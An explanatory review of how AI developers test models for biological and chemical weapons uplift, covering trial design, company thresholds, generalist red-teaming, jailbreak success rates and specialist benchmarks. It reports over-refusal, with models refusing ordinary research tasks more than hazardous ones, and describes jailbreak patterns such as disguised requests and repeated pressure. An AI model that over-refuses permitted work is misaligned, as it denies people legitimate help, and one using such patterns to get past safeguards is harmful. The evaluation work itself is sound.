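# Why testing AI for biological and chemical weapons risk needs specialists, and how large technology companies obtain them

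## What an uplift evaluation measures and where it needs specialists

An uplift evaluation measures how much access to an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots, improves a person's ability to carry out a task. For biological and chemical weapons, the developer needs to determine before release whether the model would enable someone to make or use a weapon who otherwise could not. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, like the specialised AI companies, have published safety frameworks under which they add safeguards or stop the release if the risk is high enough.

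A developer has to find out what people can do with a model's help, because reading the model's output is not enough to show how much it helps them. A textbook passage about a toxin gives someone nothing they couldn't have found in a library. Someone who learns why a cell culture keeps dying may gain a good deal, even though the model's reply looks entirely innocent.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

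Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than a similar person can without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), who want AI developers to measure it routinely, define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The term is often used more loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies a gain, although people sometimes do worse with a model than without one.

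The most direct way to measure uplift is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or without it (the control arm) and compare the results. Suppose 10% of the control arm and 20% of the assisted participants complete a laboratory exercise. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates, which epidemiologists call the risk ratio, is 2.

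Both figures are correct, but they can give very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 2% also has a risk ratio of 2, though it means one extra success per hundred people. A rise from 60% to 70% is also 10 points, and its ratio is less than 1.2. The choice of measure matters most for capable attackers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a state programme may gain little in relative terms because it starts from a high level, yet a modest improvement there could matter more than a large one for a lone amateur.

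How many people would the invented trial need? Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. The standard approximation for the number of people in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196

The first bracket holds the constants for the 5% and the 80%, the second holds the random variation in the two success rates, and the divisor is the square of the difference between those rates. A trial therefore needs about 392 people to reliably detect a model doubling the success rate. With ten people in each arm, the expected result is one success against two, and a single lucky participant could erase the difference.

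A trial needs more participants when success is rare. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per arm. For the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of assisted novices would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial was underpowered. A stricter standard of proof also requires more participants. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which would raise the earlier figure of 196 to about 333.

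Few studies come near such numbers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biosecurity and other fields for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, and the median study had 110 participants. A pass-or-fail trial with two arms of 55, in which 10% of controls succeed, reaches 80% power only if the model roughly triples the success rate. Graded marks give more information than a pass or a fail, so trials that use them can need fewer people, which is one reason to score written plans.

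The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing, and with it the goal of statistical power. It argues that regulators and designers do not face a single go/no-go decision and would learn more from a rich description of how people use the model. That view is reasonable for research into mechanisms, but it conflicts with the companies' own frameworks, which require someone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

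### Compared with what, and for whom

Participants in the control arm can normally use the internet, because an attacker could too. If they had no internet access, the measured uplift would include help that participants could have found on Wikipedia. The developer wants to know how much the model adds to search engines, online textbooks and instructional videos.

The internet of 2026 is full of AI, so researchers have to block chatbots and AI search summaries to keep the control group from using AI. They also have to decide which year's internet to use as the baseline. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that Anthropic then measured against online resources from 2023 and OpenAI against tools from 2021, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of testing. If the baseline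 keeps moving, each new model may seem to add little even as the total increase becomes alarming, but a fixed baseline gets further each year from what an attacker can actually use.

Some developers compare one model with another. In the trial described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices made plans with the company's new model, Beam, and ten with a rival, Kimi K3. This comparison can show whether releasing Beam adds to what is already available, but by itself it cannot show how much either model helps beyond a search engine. Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift therefore has to rest on the quality of the plans alone.

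The choice of participants matters as much as the comparison. Novice uplift concerns the many people with little training, most of them lacking basic competence, who might try to make something already known. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, gives the example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Expert uplift concerns the much smaller number of people with doctoral training, perhaps inside a state programme, who might produce something new or more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement among its members only on the importance of measuring novice uplift.

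Novice uplift and expert uplift need different trials. Students can stand in for novices, but a trial of expert uplift needs specialists as participants and a task hard enough that they often fail it unaided. Finding no uplift in one group is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### What the companies' thresholds claim

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company's framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. Amazon sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it by giving "expert-level, interactive instruction" that amounts to "material uplift" over public research and tools. With that help, a "non-subject matter expert" could "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon.

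Each phrase requires its own evidence. Only a specialist can judge whether instruction is expert-level. Measuring uplift beyond public tools requires a control group, and each participant must be a "non-subject matter expert." "Reliably" refers to how often people would succeed, which can only be tested indirectly because volunteers cannot be allowed to build a weapon.

Microsoft grades the risk instead. The version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dated February 2026 has four levels:

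| Level | What the model does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only information that is already public | Release allowed under the ordinary programme |
| Medium | Gives "some assistance" to someone with PhD-level training in developing a known threat | Release allowed under the ordinary programme |
| High | Gives "meaningful uplift" to such an expert with a novel threat, or to someone with a science or engineering education with a known one | Further review and mitigations |
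| Critical | Gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person with a known one | Further review and mitigations |

Only the lowest level is about what the model writes. Each of the others describes a kind of person and what that person becomes better able to do. Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, also described small cells with low or moderate skill succeeding at complex chemical and biological work. Getting a model to write an alarming paragraph does not show that the paragraph is correct, or that the person described could act on it.

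The words "material", "meaningful" and "significant" remain a weak point. There was no agreement on how much uplift they meant when the Forum wrote, and the Forum conceded that developers must use their own judgement.

### The steps of an evaluation and the people they need

An evaluation starts with a scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what money and equipment they have, and which part of the route to a weapon the test will cover. Writing it requires a weapons or security analyst who has studied how terrorists, criminals and past weapons programmes operated and where they failed. The analyst has to work with a virologist or chemist, because the analyst may not know which technical step is the hard one. Microsoft brings outside experts into its risk modelling at this stage to help identify actors and technical bottlenecks. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later. One researcher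 interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied.

A specialist in the subject then writes the tasks, such as a virologist for viruses or a chemist for chemistry. A specialist from a neighbouring field is not always a suitable substitute. Since the real task is off limits, designers choose a proxy task, which is a harmless task that needs similar skills. For instance, diluting a yellow food dye to an exact series of strengths tests whether someone can measure tiny volumes accurately. Keeping an ordinary laboratory cell line alive through several transfers tests whether they can work without contaminating it. Hong and colleagues used both tasks. Tasks like these take place in a wet lab, where people handle cells, microbes or chemicals.

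Wet-lab work involves tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing or watching and that written instructions convey poorly. A baker can follow a complete and correct recipe and still make a bad first loaf because they don't know how the dough should feel. In a laboratory, the equivalent is seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of the debate over synthetic biology, finds that assessments of the biological threat often overlook such skill and focus on access to materials and published research. If a novice lacks tacit knowledge, a model that writes flawless protocols may help them less than its test scores suggest. But the barrier may be lower than past experience implies if a model can identify what is wrong with a culture from a photograph.

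A bench practitioner, who carries out the procedures every week, is the person to consult on this. A virologist may know the theory of a method thoroughly but not have performed it for years. The practitioner tries out the proxy task, decides what result counts as success, and spots instructions that read well but would fail in practice. Practitioners can still misjudge beginners. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some tasks proved harder for novices than expert advice and pilot runs had suggested. Cell culture, which the researchers expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, went better than forecast.

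The third step is to supply a baseline. The control arm shows what unaided novices can do. An expert baseline, the score specialists get on the same test, shows how far novices are from expert performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses both, comparing experts, unaided novices, assisted novices and models working alone. The specialists' exact field matters in this step because they take the test themselves, and a plant biologist's score is a poor baseline for a virology test. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to report who supplied the human baseline, how those people were recruited and what conditions they worked under.

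The trial manager recruits and randomises participants, stops the control arm from using chatbots, and makes sure that the model does not change during the trial. This person needs training in experiments with human subjects, and a statistician, more than knowledge of pathogens. A trial in a wet lab also needs someone responsible for safety. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 12 had subject specialists on the team and 8 had social scientists. The Frontier Model Forum remarks that uplift studies "do not require biosafety experts", which is true of the participants, who in a novice trial must not be experts, and largely true of the manager, but not of the people who choose the scenario, write the tasks or mark the results.

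Uplift evaluations need specialists most for marking, because only a person who knows the field can judge whether a written plan would work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method that Amazon staff developed with the contractor Nemesys Insights, divides the marking between technical and operational specialists. Technical markers generally needed either a doctorate in the relevant science, completed or at an advanced stage, or direct expertise in the weapons. Operational markers came from research on violent groups, or from military, intelligence or police work, and typically had at least ten years' experience. The division makes sense because a chemically sound plan can still fail if carrying it out would get its author arrested.

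At least two markers of each kind scored every plan without knowing whether its author had used the model, and an adjudicator stepped in when scores differed too much. Reflection had only one specialist apply a rubric, so there is no way to tell whether a second specialist would have agreed.

The last step is to decide whether the uplift is material, and evaluators should set the rule for this before they see the results. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material when the improvement on a measure is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of comparisons, and is at least 10% of that measure's range. For estimated success, on a scale from 0 to 100%, that means a rise of at least 10 percentage points. Both conditions must hold when people plan from scratch and again when they revise an earlier plan.

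That gives Amazon's "material" a definite size, but the 10 points measure specialists' opinions of plans that nobody carried out. A statistician can say whether the rise is real, but the virologist or chemist, the bench practitioner and the security analyst have to judge whether it means a person could now "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The executives who decide on release have to rely on that judgement.

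## What red-teaming by generalists can and cannot show

Red-teaming is one of the most common ways to test an AI model before release. The term comes from security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. In generalist red-teaming, people chosen for their skill at provoking forbidden outputs try to make a model break its developer's content rules. Companies use it to test for risks involving hate speech and self-harm as well as weapons. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

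Generalists can do much useful work on biological and chemical risks, but they cannot tell a developer whether the answers they extract from a model would work in a laboratory.

### How Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report, describes how Microsoft AI, Microsoft's in-house model division, built and tested a reasoning model of the same name. The red team consisted of safety researchers from the division and annotators recruited from outside it. They ran more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 policy categories, in fifteen engagements spread over the early, middle and late stages of development.

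Each annotator received a list of scenarios, each with a goal, some background and a policy to attack. The annotator then talked to the model for five to ten turns, because a model that refuses at first may comply later. When the model broke the policy, the annotator recorded the outcome, the severity, the turn of the first violation and the text of the worst one. The turn matters because a safeguard that fails immediately needs a different fix from one that fails only after repeated attempts.

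Microsoft AI screened the annotators for skill at adversarial prompting, which is a sensible qualification for most of the 25 categories. For example, anyone who has read the policy on hate speech can tell whether a reply violates it, and the hard part is getting the model to produce such a reply.

The team used the results mainly to improve the model. Six patterns of attack recurred across annotators and model versions, and most involved disguising the purpose of a request or pressing the model repeatedly after it refused. The team used these patterns as a checklist when collecting new test prompts and writing instructions for the AI judges, which are language models that mark another model's output. It also added some findings to the training data. During training, a reply that the safety judge marks as breaking policy gets the lowest possible reward, however good it is otherwise. Microsoft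 AI found this strict rule necessary because its general reward model, trained on human preferences, had given 87.8% of policy-breaking replies a score of 3 or more out of 5.

Attacks in the top-priority categories succeeded about 22% less often against the final candidate than against the versions before mitigation. Microsoft AI gives separate reductions of about 44% for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health. These are worthwhile improvements, and they all concern how easily attacks on the model succeed.

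### Why refusal scores do not measure capability

A separate automated evaluation scores CBRN on its own. On highly sensitive requests, an AI judge rates the safety of each reply from 1 to 5, and the model passes with a score above 3. To check whether the model refuses too often, a judge also flags refusals, hedging and unnecessary partial refusals on low-risk requests that it should answer. MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories, and CBRN was among its largest gains.

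A model with a schoolchild's knowledge of biology and a model with a virologist's both get a perfect safety score if they decline every dangerous request. The over-refusal score requires the model to answer, but the judge checks only whether it did, so a confident and wrong explanation of how yeast ferments sugar counts as much as a correct one.

A model's resistance to pressure does not reliably indicate how much hazardous knowledge it has or how severe its answers are when it complies. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. It measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, resistance with conversations that applied growing pressure, and the severity of what the models wrote when they complied. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but their resistance scores were 89.9 and 60.2 out of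 100. Across all twelve models, resistance varied by 39 points and severity by less than 9. Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the strongest resistance, but its answers were the most severe when it did comply.

Some of this resistance came from outside the models. Three of the Claude models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of turns, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a filter between the model and the user. A company can change or remove such a filter without changing what the model can do.

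A model's capability matters to its developer even if the model refuses harmful requests, partly because refusals can fail. In Microsoft AI's automated suite of about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, the simplest attacks on MAI-Thinking-1 succeeded about 4% of the time and the most adaptive about 27%. The harm from those failures depends on the quality of the model's answers.

Another reason is that Microsoft AI sets its release bar for safety scores relative to what it can currently achieve. In each release cycle, it plots the best available trade-offs between safety, over-refusal and general quality, and places the bar at a fixed percentile along that curve. This is a reasonable way to keep improving refusal behaviour, but a capability threshold cannot be set this way, because the amount of help that would enable someone to make a weapon does not depend on how well current models refuse. A model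 could pass the safety bar in every cycle and still give material uplift to anyone who got past its safeguards.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of CBRN weapons may not need testing for that risk. The paper draws on the experience of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests products from across the company. Skipping the tests would save scarce specialist time, but someone first has to establish that the model's knowledge is rudimentary, and refusal scores cannot show that. MAI-Thinking-1 is not an obvious candidate for the exemption, because it has about a trillion parameters and its training data includes academic papers. Microsoft AI left uplift evaluation out of scope for this release, so the published scores do not show whether the model's knowledge of these weapons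 is rudimentary.

### Why a reader cannot tell whether a procedure works

The argument that generalists cannot measure uplift has five steps:

1. A red-teamer counts an attack as successful when the reply breaks a written policy.
2. A careful reader can usually see this from the text, because the policy describes what a reply may contain.
3. A procedure gives uplift only if it works.
4. A working procedure and a failing one can look alike on the page, so telling them apart takes someone who knows the procedure, or an experiment.
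5. People selected for prompting skill do not, as a rule, know the procedure.

It follows that their records can show how often a model breaks policy but not whether its answers would help anyone.

A harmless example shows how misleading appearances can be. In a common teaching exercise, a student tries to identify a plant by copying a stretch of DNA from one of its leaves. The copying reaction produces nothing, so the student asks two models for help.

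One model's reply is a page of numbered steps with exact temperatures and a clear diagnosis. It attributes the failure to too little DNA and recommends adding more leaf extract. Following this plausible advice makes the reaction fail again, because leaf extract often contains plant compounds that block the copying enzyme, and more extract adds more of them. The other model's reply is a single line recommending that the student dilute the extract tenfold and repeat. This often rescues the experiment, though it sounds like a way to make a weak result weaker. The reaction needs very little DNA, and the diluted compounds no longer stop the enzyme.

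A generalist would probably mark the long answer as detailed and usable, and the short one as trivial. If the subject were dangerous, the generalist would raise a false alarm about the long answer and miss the short one. Missing the short answer is the more serious mistake, since nobody rechecks an answer marked harmless. The short answer would probably not break any content policy either.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had already encountered this limit. By October 2024, the AI Red Team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team reports that AI judges work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN, which "can be accurately evaluated only by subject matter experts". In several operations, it brought in specialists to assess content that neither its members nor an AI judge could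 evaluate. This account carries some weight because an experienced red team is describing the limits of its own competence.

Jin and colleagues compared an AI judge with three specialists in chemical and biological safety. On 50 answers, the judge rated the content 18.4 points more usable, on a 100-point scale, than the specialists did on average. On 50 conversations, it rated the models' resistance 23.8 points higher. It ranked the items in roughly the same order as the specialists, so it is of some use for comparing models, but these overestimates make it much less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

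One objection is that specialists can write their knowledge down. With an answer key, anyone can mark a test. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used this to find out what happens to the quality of answers once someone has broken through a refusal. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked whether the replies were right. They define the loss as:

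jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak removes, so a fall from 90% correct to 45% is a tax of 50%. The highest tax on mathematics was 92%, though some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. A red-teamer who counts every reply that is not a refusal as a success would have scored all of these cases the same.

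Non-specialists can mark answers using a key, but someone who knows the subject still has to write it. Keys work better for questions with one right answer than for open-ended plans, which might fail in ways the key's author did not foresee.

The claim in step 2 that a reader can recognise a policy violation also needs a qualification for biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. Of these, 61 came from ordinary published research and 46 were fictional requests in which the hazard became apparent only after some analysis of the biological data. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the ordinary tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Systems that refused more of the hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more of the ordinary ones (correlation 0.91), and most systems refused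 the ordinary tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals followed the wording of a request more than the biology behind it. For instance, one ordinary task mentioned a snake toxin but resembled research on antivenoms. An annotator who doesn't know biology would also have little but the wording to go on. Generalists can therefore check whether a model refuses requests already classified as dangerous, but in this field they may need a specialist to do the classifying.

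### What an attack success rate can hide

Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, examine when two such rates can be compared and explain why the choice of judge matters so much.

They separate the judge's verdict from true success, which they suggest thinking of as an expert's ruling on whether the reply breaks the stated policy. If attacks truly succeed in a share α of cases, the rate that a judge reports will on average be:

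reported rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. In their example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on both. But the reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other. The systems are equally safe, and the difference in reported rates comes entirely from the judge's errors.

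The same formula can describe a generalist who judges whether laboratory procedures would work. Suppose a model writes 100 procedures, of which 10 would succeed. The generalist accepts 9 of those 10, but also accepts 60 of the 90 that would fail, because they read well, and so reports a success rate of 69%. A later model writes 100 procedures, of which 30 would succeed. The generalist accepts the same proportions as before, 27 of the 30 and about 47 of the other 70, and reports 74%. The reported rate has risen by only five points although the true rate has tripled. A developer relying on these judgments would overestimate the danger at first and then miss the increase.

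Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method got 392 tries at each request and the other got one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Rates from early and late stages of testing may also differ for reasons other than changes in the model. Microsoft AI made its evaluations broader and harder as MAI-Thinking-1 improved, so if the final figures include the harder scenarios, the true improvement may be larger than 22%.

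Test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and found several that no sensible policy would forbid, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They could tell that this request was harmless because everyone knows roughly what a dating app is. A list of chemistry requests could contain just as many harmless items, and a team without a chemist would have trouble spotting them.

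Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the company's researchers found significant validity gaps in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of AI judges, and that these gaps can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

### What generalists contribute

Generalist testing is still useful for biology and chemistry, most of all for testing safeguards. In Microsoft AI's programme, the same few attack patterns accounted for most successes across the policy categories. A way of disguising requests that a tester discovers while working on self-harm may therefore also get a biological request past a filter, and a generalist can try it on requests that a specialist has supplied. One success shows that the safeguard can be bypassed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", and their criticism of success rates does not apply to it. Failing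 to bypass a safeguard is much weaker evidence that it works.

Prompting skill also helps when specialists test what a model can do. A virologist who keeps getting refusals might conclude that the model is no help, when a better prompter would have got a full answer. Nikolić and colleagues' results suggest that a clumsy way past the refusal could also produce a poor answer, making the model look less capable than it is. A developer can avoid much of this by giving the specialists a version without safety training. But someone still has to find the prompts that bring out the model's best work, and a scientist who rarely uses chatbots may not be the right person.

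Red teams also bring tools and practices that a specialist's test would need. The AI Red Team built PyRIT, a free software framework that generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks automatically and scores the replies. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, repeated runs help estimate how often a failure occurs. If a team already keeps careful records and can get access to unreleased models, a virologist who joins it can use both.

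Specialists also could not easily read all of Microsoft AI's scenarios, which run five to ten turns each and total between 11,000 and 22,000 turns of conversation. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues needed 46 technical and 32 operational specialists to give each written plan four to six ratings.

One compromise is for generalists to do the searching and pass the worst replies to specialists. The records from MAI-Thinking-1 would suit this, since annotators saved the text of the worst violation each time. Specialists could read the saved text and dismiss answers that sound confident but would fail. They would not see a one-line tip that would rescue an experiment, however, because no annotator would have flagged it. To catch such replies, specialists would also have to read a sample of the conversations that annotators judged harmless, and help choose which scenarios the annotators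 ran.

A company that buys red-teaming therefore has to ask what its testers are expert in. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for new ways of evaluating AI, defines expert red-teamers as professionals skilled in either adversarial misuse or the underlying subject, so a team of "experts" might include no scientists. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with practitioners, found no standard criteria for selecting the people who judge the results. For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state the specific qualifications of their human graders, because people without enough knowledge of the field may be unsuitable. Microsoft counts the outside firms it uses for general red-teaming separately from the firms and government institutes it consults on biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

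## Tests written and marked by specialists

Virologists couldn't read every reply from every new model, so they write difficult questions and answers, which a computer can use to test any number of models. AI developers call a set of such questions a benchmark and run several benchmarks before a major release. A score well below that of specialists used to be good evidence that a model could do little to help someone make a weapon. The leading models now outscore specialists on most of these tests, so developers need other evidence.

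### How specialists make a question set

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 4,157 questions in its first version. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to get through. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face at those stages. Public questions about the most dangerous steps would themselves be a hazard, so the questions cover knowledge that comes just before those steps, resembles them or forms one part of them. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

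The team then looked for questions that were still too sensitive to publish. It dropped any question that a specialist flagged, and two more specialists checked every question in biology and chemistry. Lawyers advised on whether publication would comply with US export controls. In biology alone, the team removed 122 questions.

Li and colleagues later privately tested two models on those 122 questions, and each scored about as well on them as on the public questions. Scores on the two sets were still close after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from both models, a procedure known as unlearning. The public questions therefore seem a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones, although two models are a small sample and the questions test knowledge more than laboratory skill.

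Questions about laboratory work need writers who have done that work. For the troubleshooting part of *LABBench2*, a large biology benchmark, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) hired specialists who had a PhD or were working towards one. Each specialist took a real protocol and introduced an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous failure. The question describes the failure and asks which error caused it.

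Making the failure unambiguous is harder than it sounds. Schoolchildren extract DNA from strawberries by mashing the fruit with salt and washing-up liquid, filtering it and pouring cold alcohol on top, which makes the DNA appear as white strands. A question writer could replace the alcohol with water and ask why no strands formed. That question has one clear answer, because DNA stays dissolved in water. If the writer halved the washing-up liquid instead, there might or might not be fewer strands, and a reader could equally blame poor mashing. A second specialist has to catch ambiguous questions like that.

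A model may also have read a protocol, and discussions of what goes wrong with it, during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test called TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote out procedures they had personally used in the laboratory. They had to significantly change several steps of any procedure that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each of 52 protocols, and other experts reviewed their work.

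Specialists also take the test themselves to provide the expert baseline. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI recruited 12 scientists with PhDs and uses the 80th percentile of their scores as the baseline, so this figure depends largely on the third- and fourth-best of the 12. Specialists often answer only some of the questions. In its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio reports that the model outscored every specialist on a test of rare biological knowledge except one, who had answered two questions.

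### Four tests and the skills they sample

WMDP mainly tests recall. A WMDP-style question about the strawberry experiment would ask which of four liquids makes dissolved DNA clump together. A computer checks the answer against a key, and random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues found that Yi-34B, a freely downloadable model of modest size, already scored 76% on the biology questions in 2024, so the test had little room to distinguish stronger models.

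ProtocolQA tests troubleshooting with 108 questions, each about how to fix the procedure in a failed experiment. The original version was multiple choice, which Laurent and colleagues describe as a concession to make marking easier. A solver can answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the bad options, but someone whose experiment has failed has no list of options. OpenAI therefore removed the options and asks for a short written answer.

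BioLP-Bench, from 2024, also concerns mistakes in laboratory protocols. It has 800 items based on 11 protocols. Because the answers are long, an AI judge marks them against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The *BioLP-Bench* page on LLM Stats, a benchmark-tracking site, lists a score of 37% for xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closest to measuring a virologist's working judgement. SecureBio built its 322 questions with virologists who had PhDs or were studying for them. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The candidate gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. The questions cover methods that could be misused but leave out overtly hazardous material.

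SecureBio had 36 virologists take the test. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they averaged 22.1% even with internet access. A recent SecureBio chart puts the baseline at 21.6%.

That figure makes virologists look worse at virology than they are. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is:

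0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225

This is almost exactly the virologists' average. By the same calculation, a model that scores 61% gets about 92% of individual statements right. The comparison is still fair, because the same rule applies to both, but it turns a moderate difference in accuracy into a score nearly three times as high.

### What a low score rules out

Laboratory work often fails, and a beginner needs someone who can work out why. OpenAI supposes that learning practical laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a beginner trying to create a known threat. A model that is much worse at troubleshooting than professionals will often give a beginner wrong advice, so it is unlikely to replace the expert help the beginner lacks.

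Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. An attacker would also need to know what to ask and be able to carry out the advice.

Even a low score never fully ruled out risk, because a model can help a novice if it is better than the help already available, even if it is worse than a specialist. A model that scored 15% on the VCT would be below the average virologist but might still give much better answers than someone who had never kept a cell culture alive. Inferring low risk from a low score was safest for models so weak that they would mislead a beginner about as often as they helped.

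Its main premise no longer holds. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the VCT, more than any virologist who had taken it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. By early December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put OpenAI's newest flagship at about 61%. Even Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, which scored 29%, is above the virologists' average.

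OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 Astra cover four troubleshooting tests. The third, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, is a set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge.

| Test | Specialist yardstick | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
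| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound, because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra scores above the 80% yardstick by either method, but below it if refusals count as wrong.

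Leaving refusals out of the score can also mislead. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, but it scored higher on the rest than GPT-5.5 did on nearly the whole test. The few questions Opus 4 answered may have been the easy ones.

As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known threats, though it said laboratory trials might change this. It had put GPT-5.6 in the same category in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Anthropic judges that its Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. High scores remove a reason to doubt that the models can give such help but do not prove that they can, and the companies have chosen to err on the side of caution.

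### What replaces a saturated test

A benchmark is saturated when capable models all score about as high as its questions allow, so their scores no longer show which model is better. OpenAI suspects that the tacit-knowledge test is saturated and that TroubleshootingBench is close to saturated, and is considering retiring both.

One response is to make the tasks more realistic. Laurent and colleagues used longer protocols and written answers, and sometimes gave the model a whole published document and asked it to find the error. Across the benchmark, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the previous version. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), the best score on the benchmark's troubleshooting questions was 63%, from an AI system built specifically for laboratory protocols.

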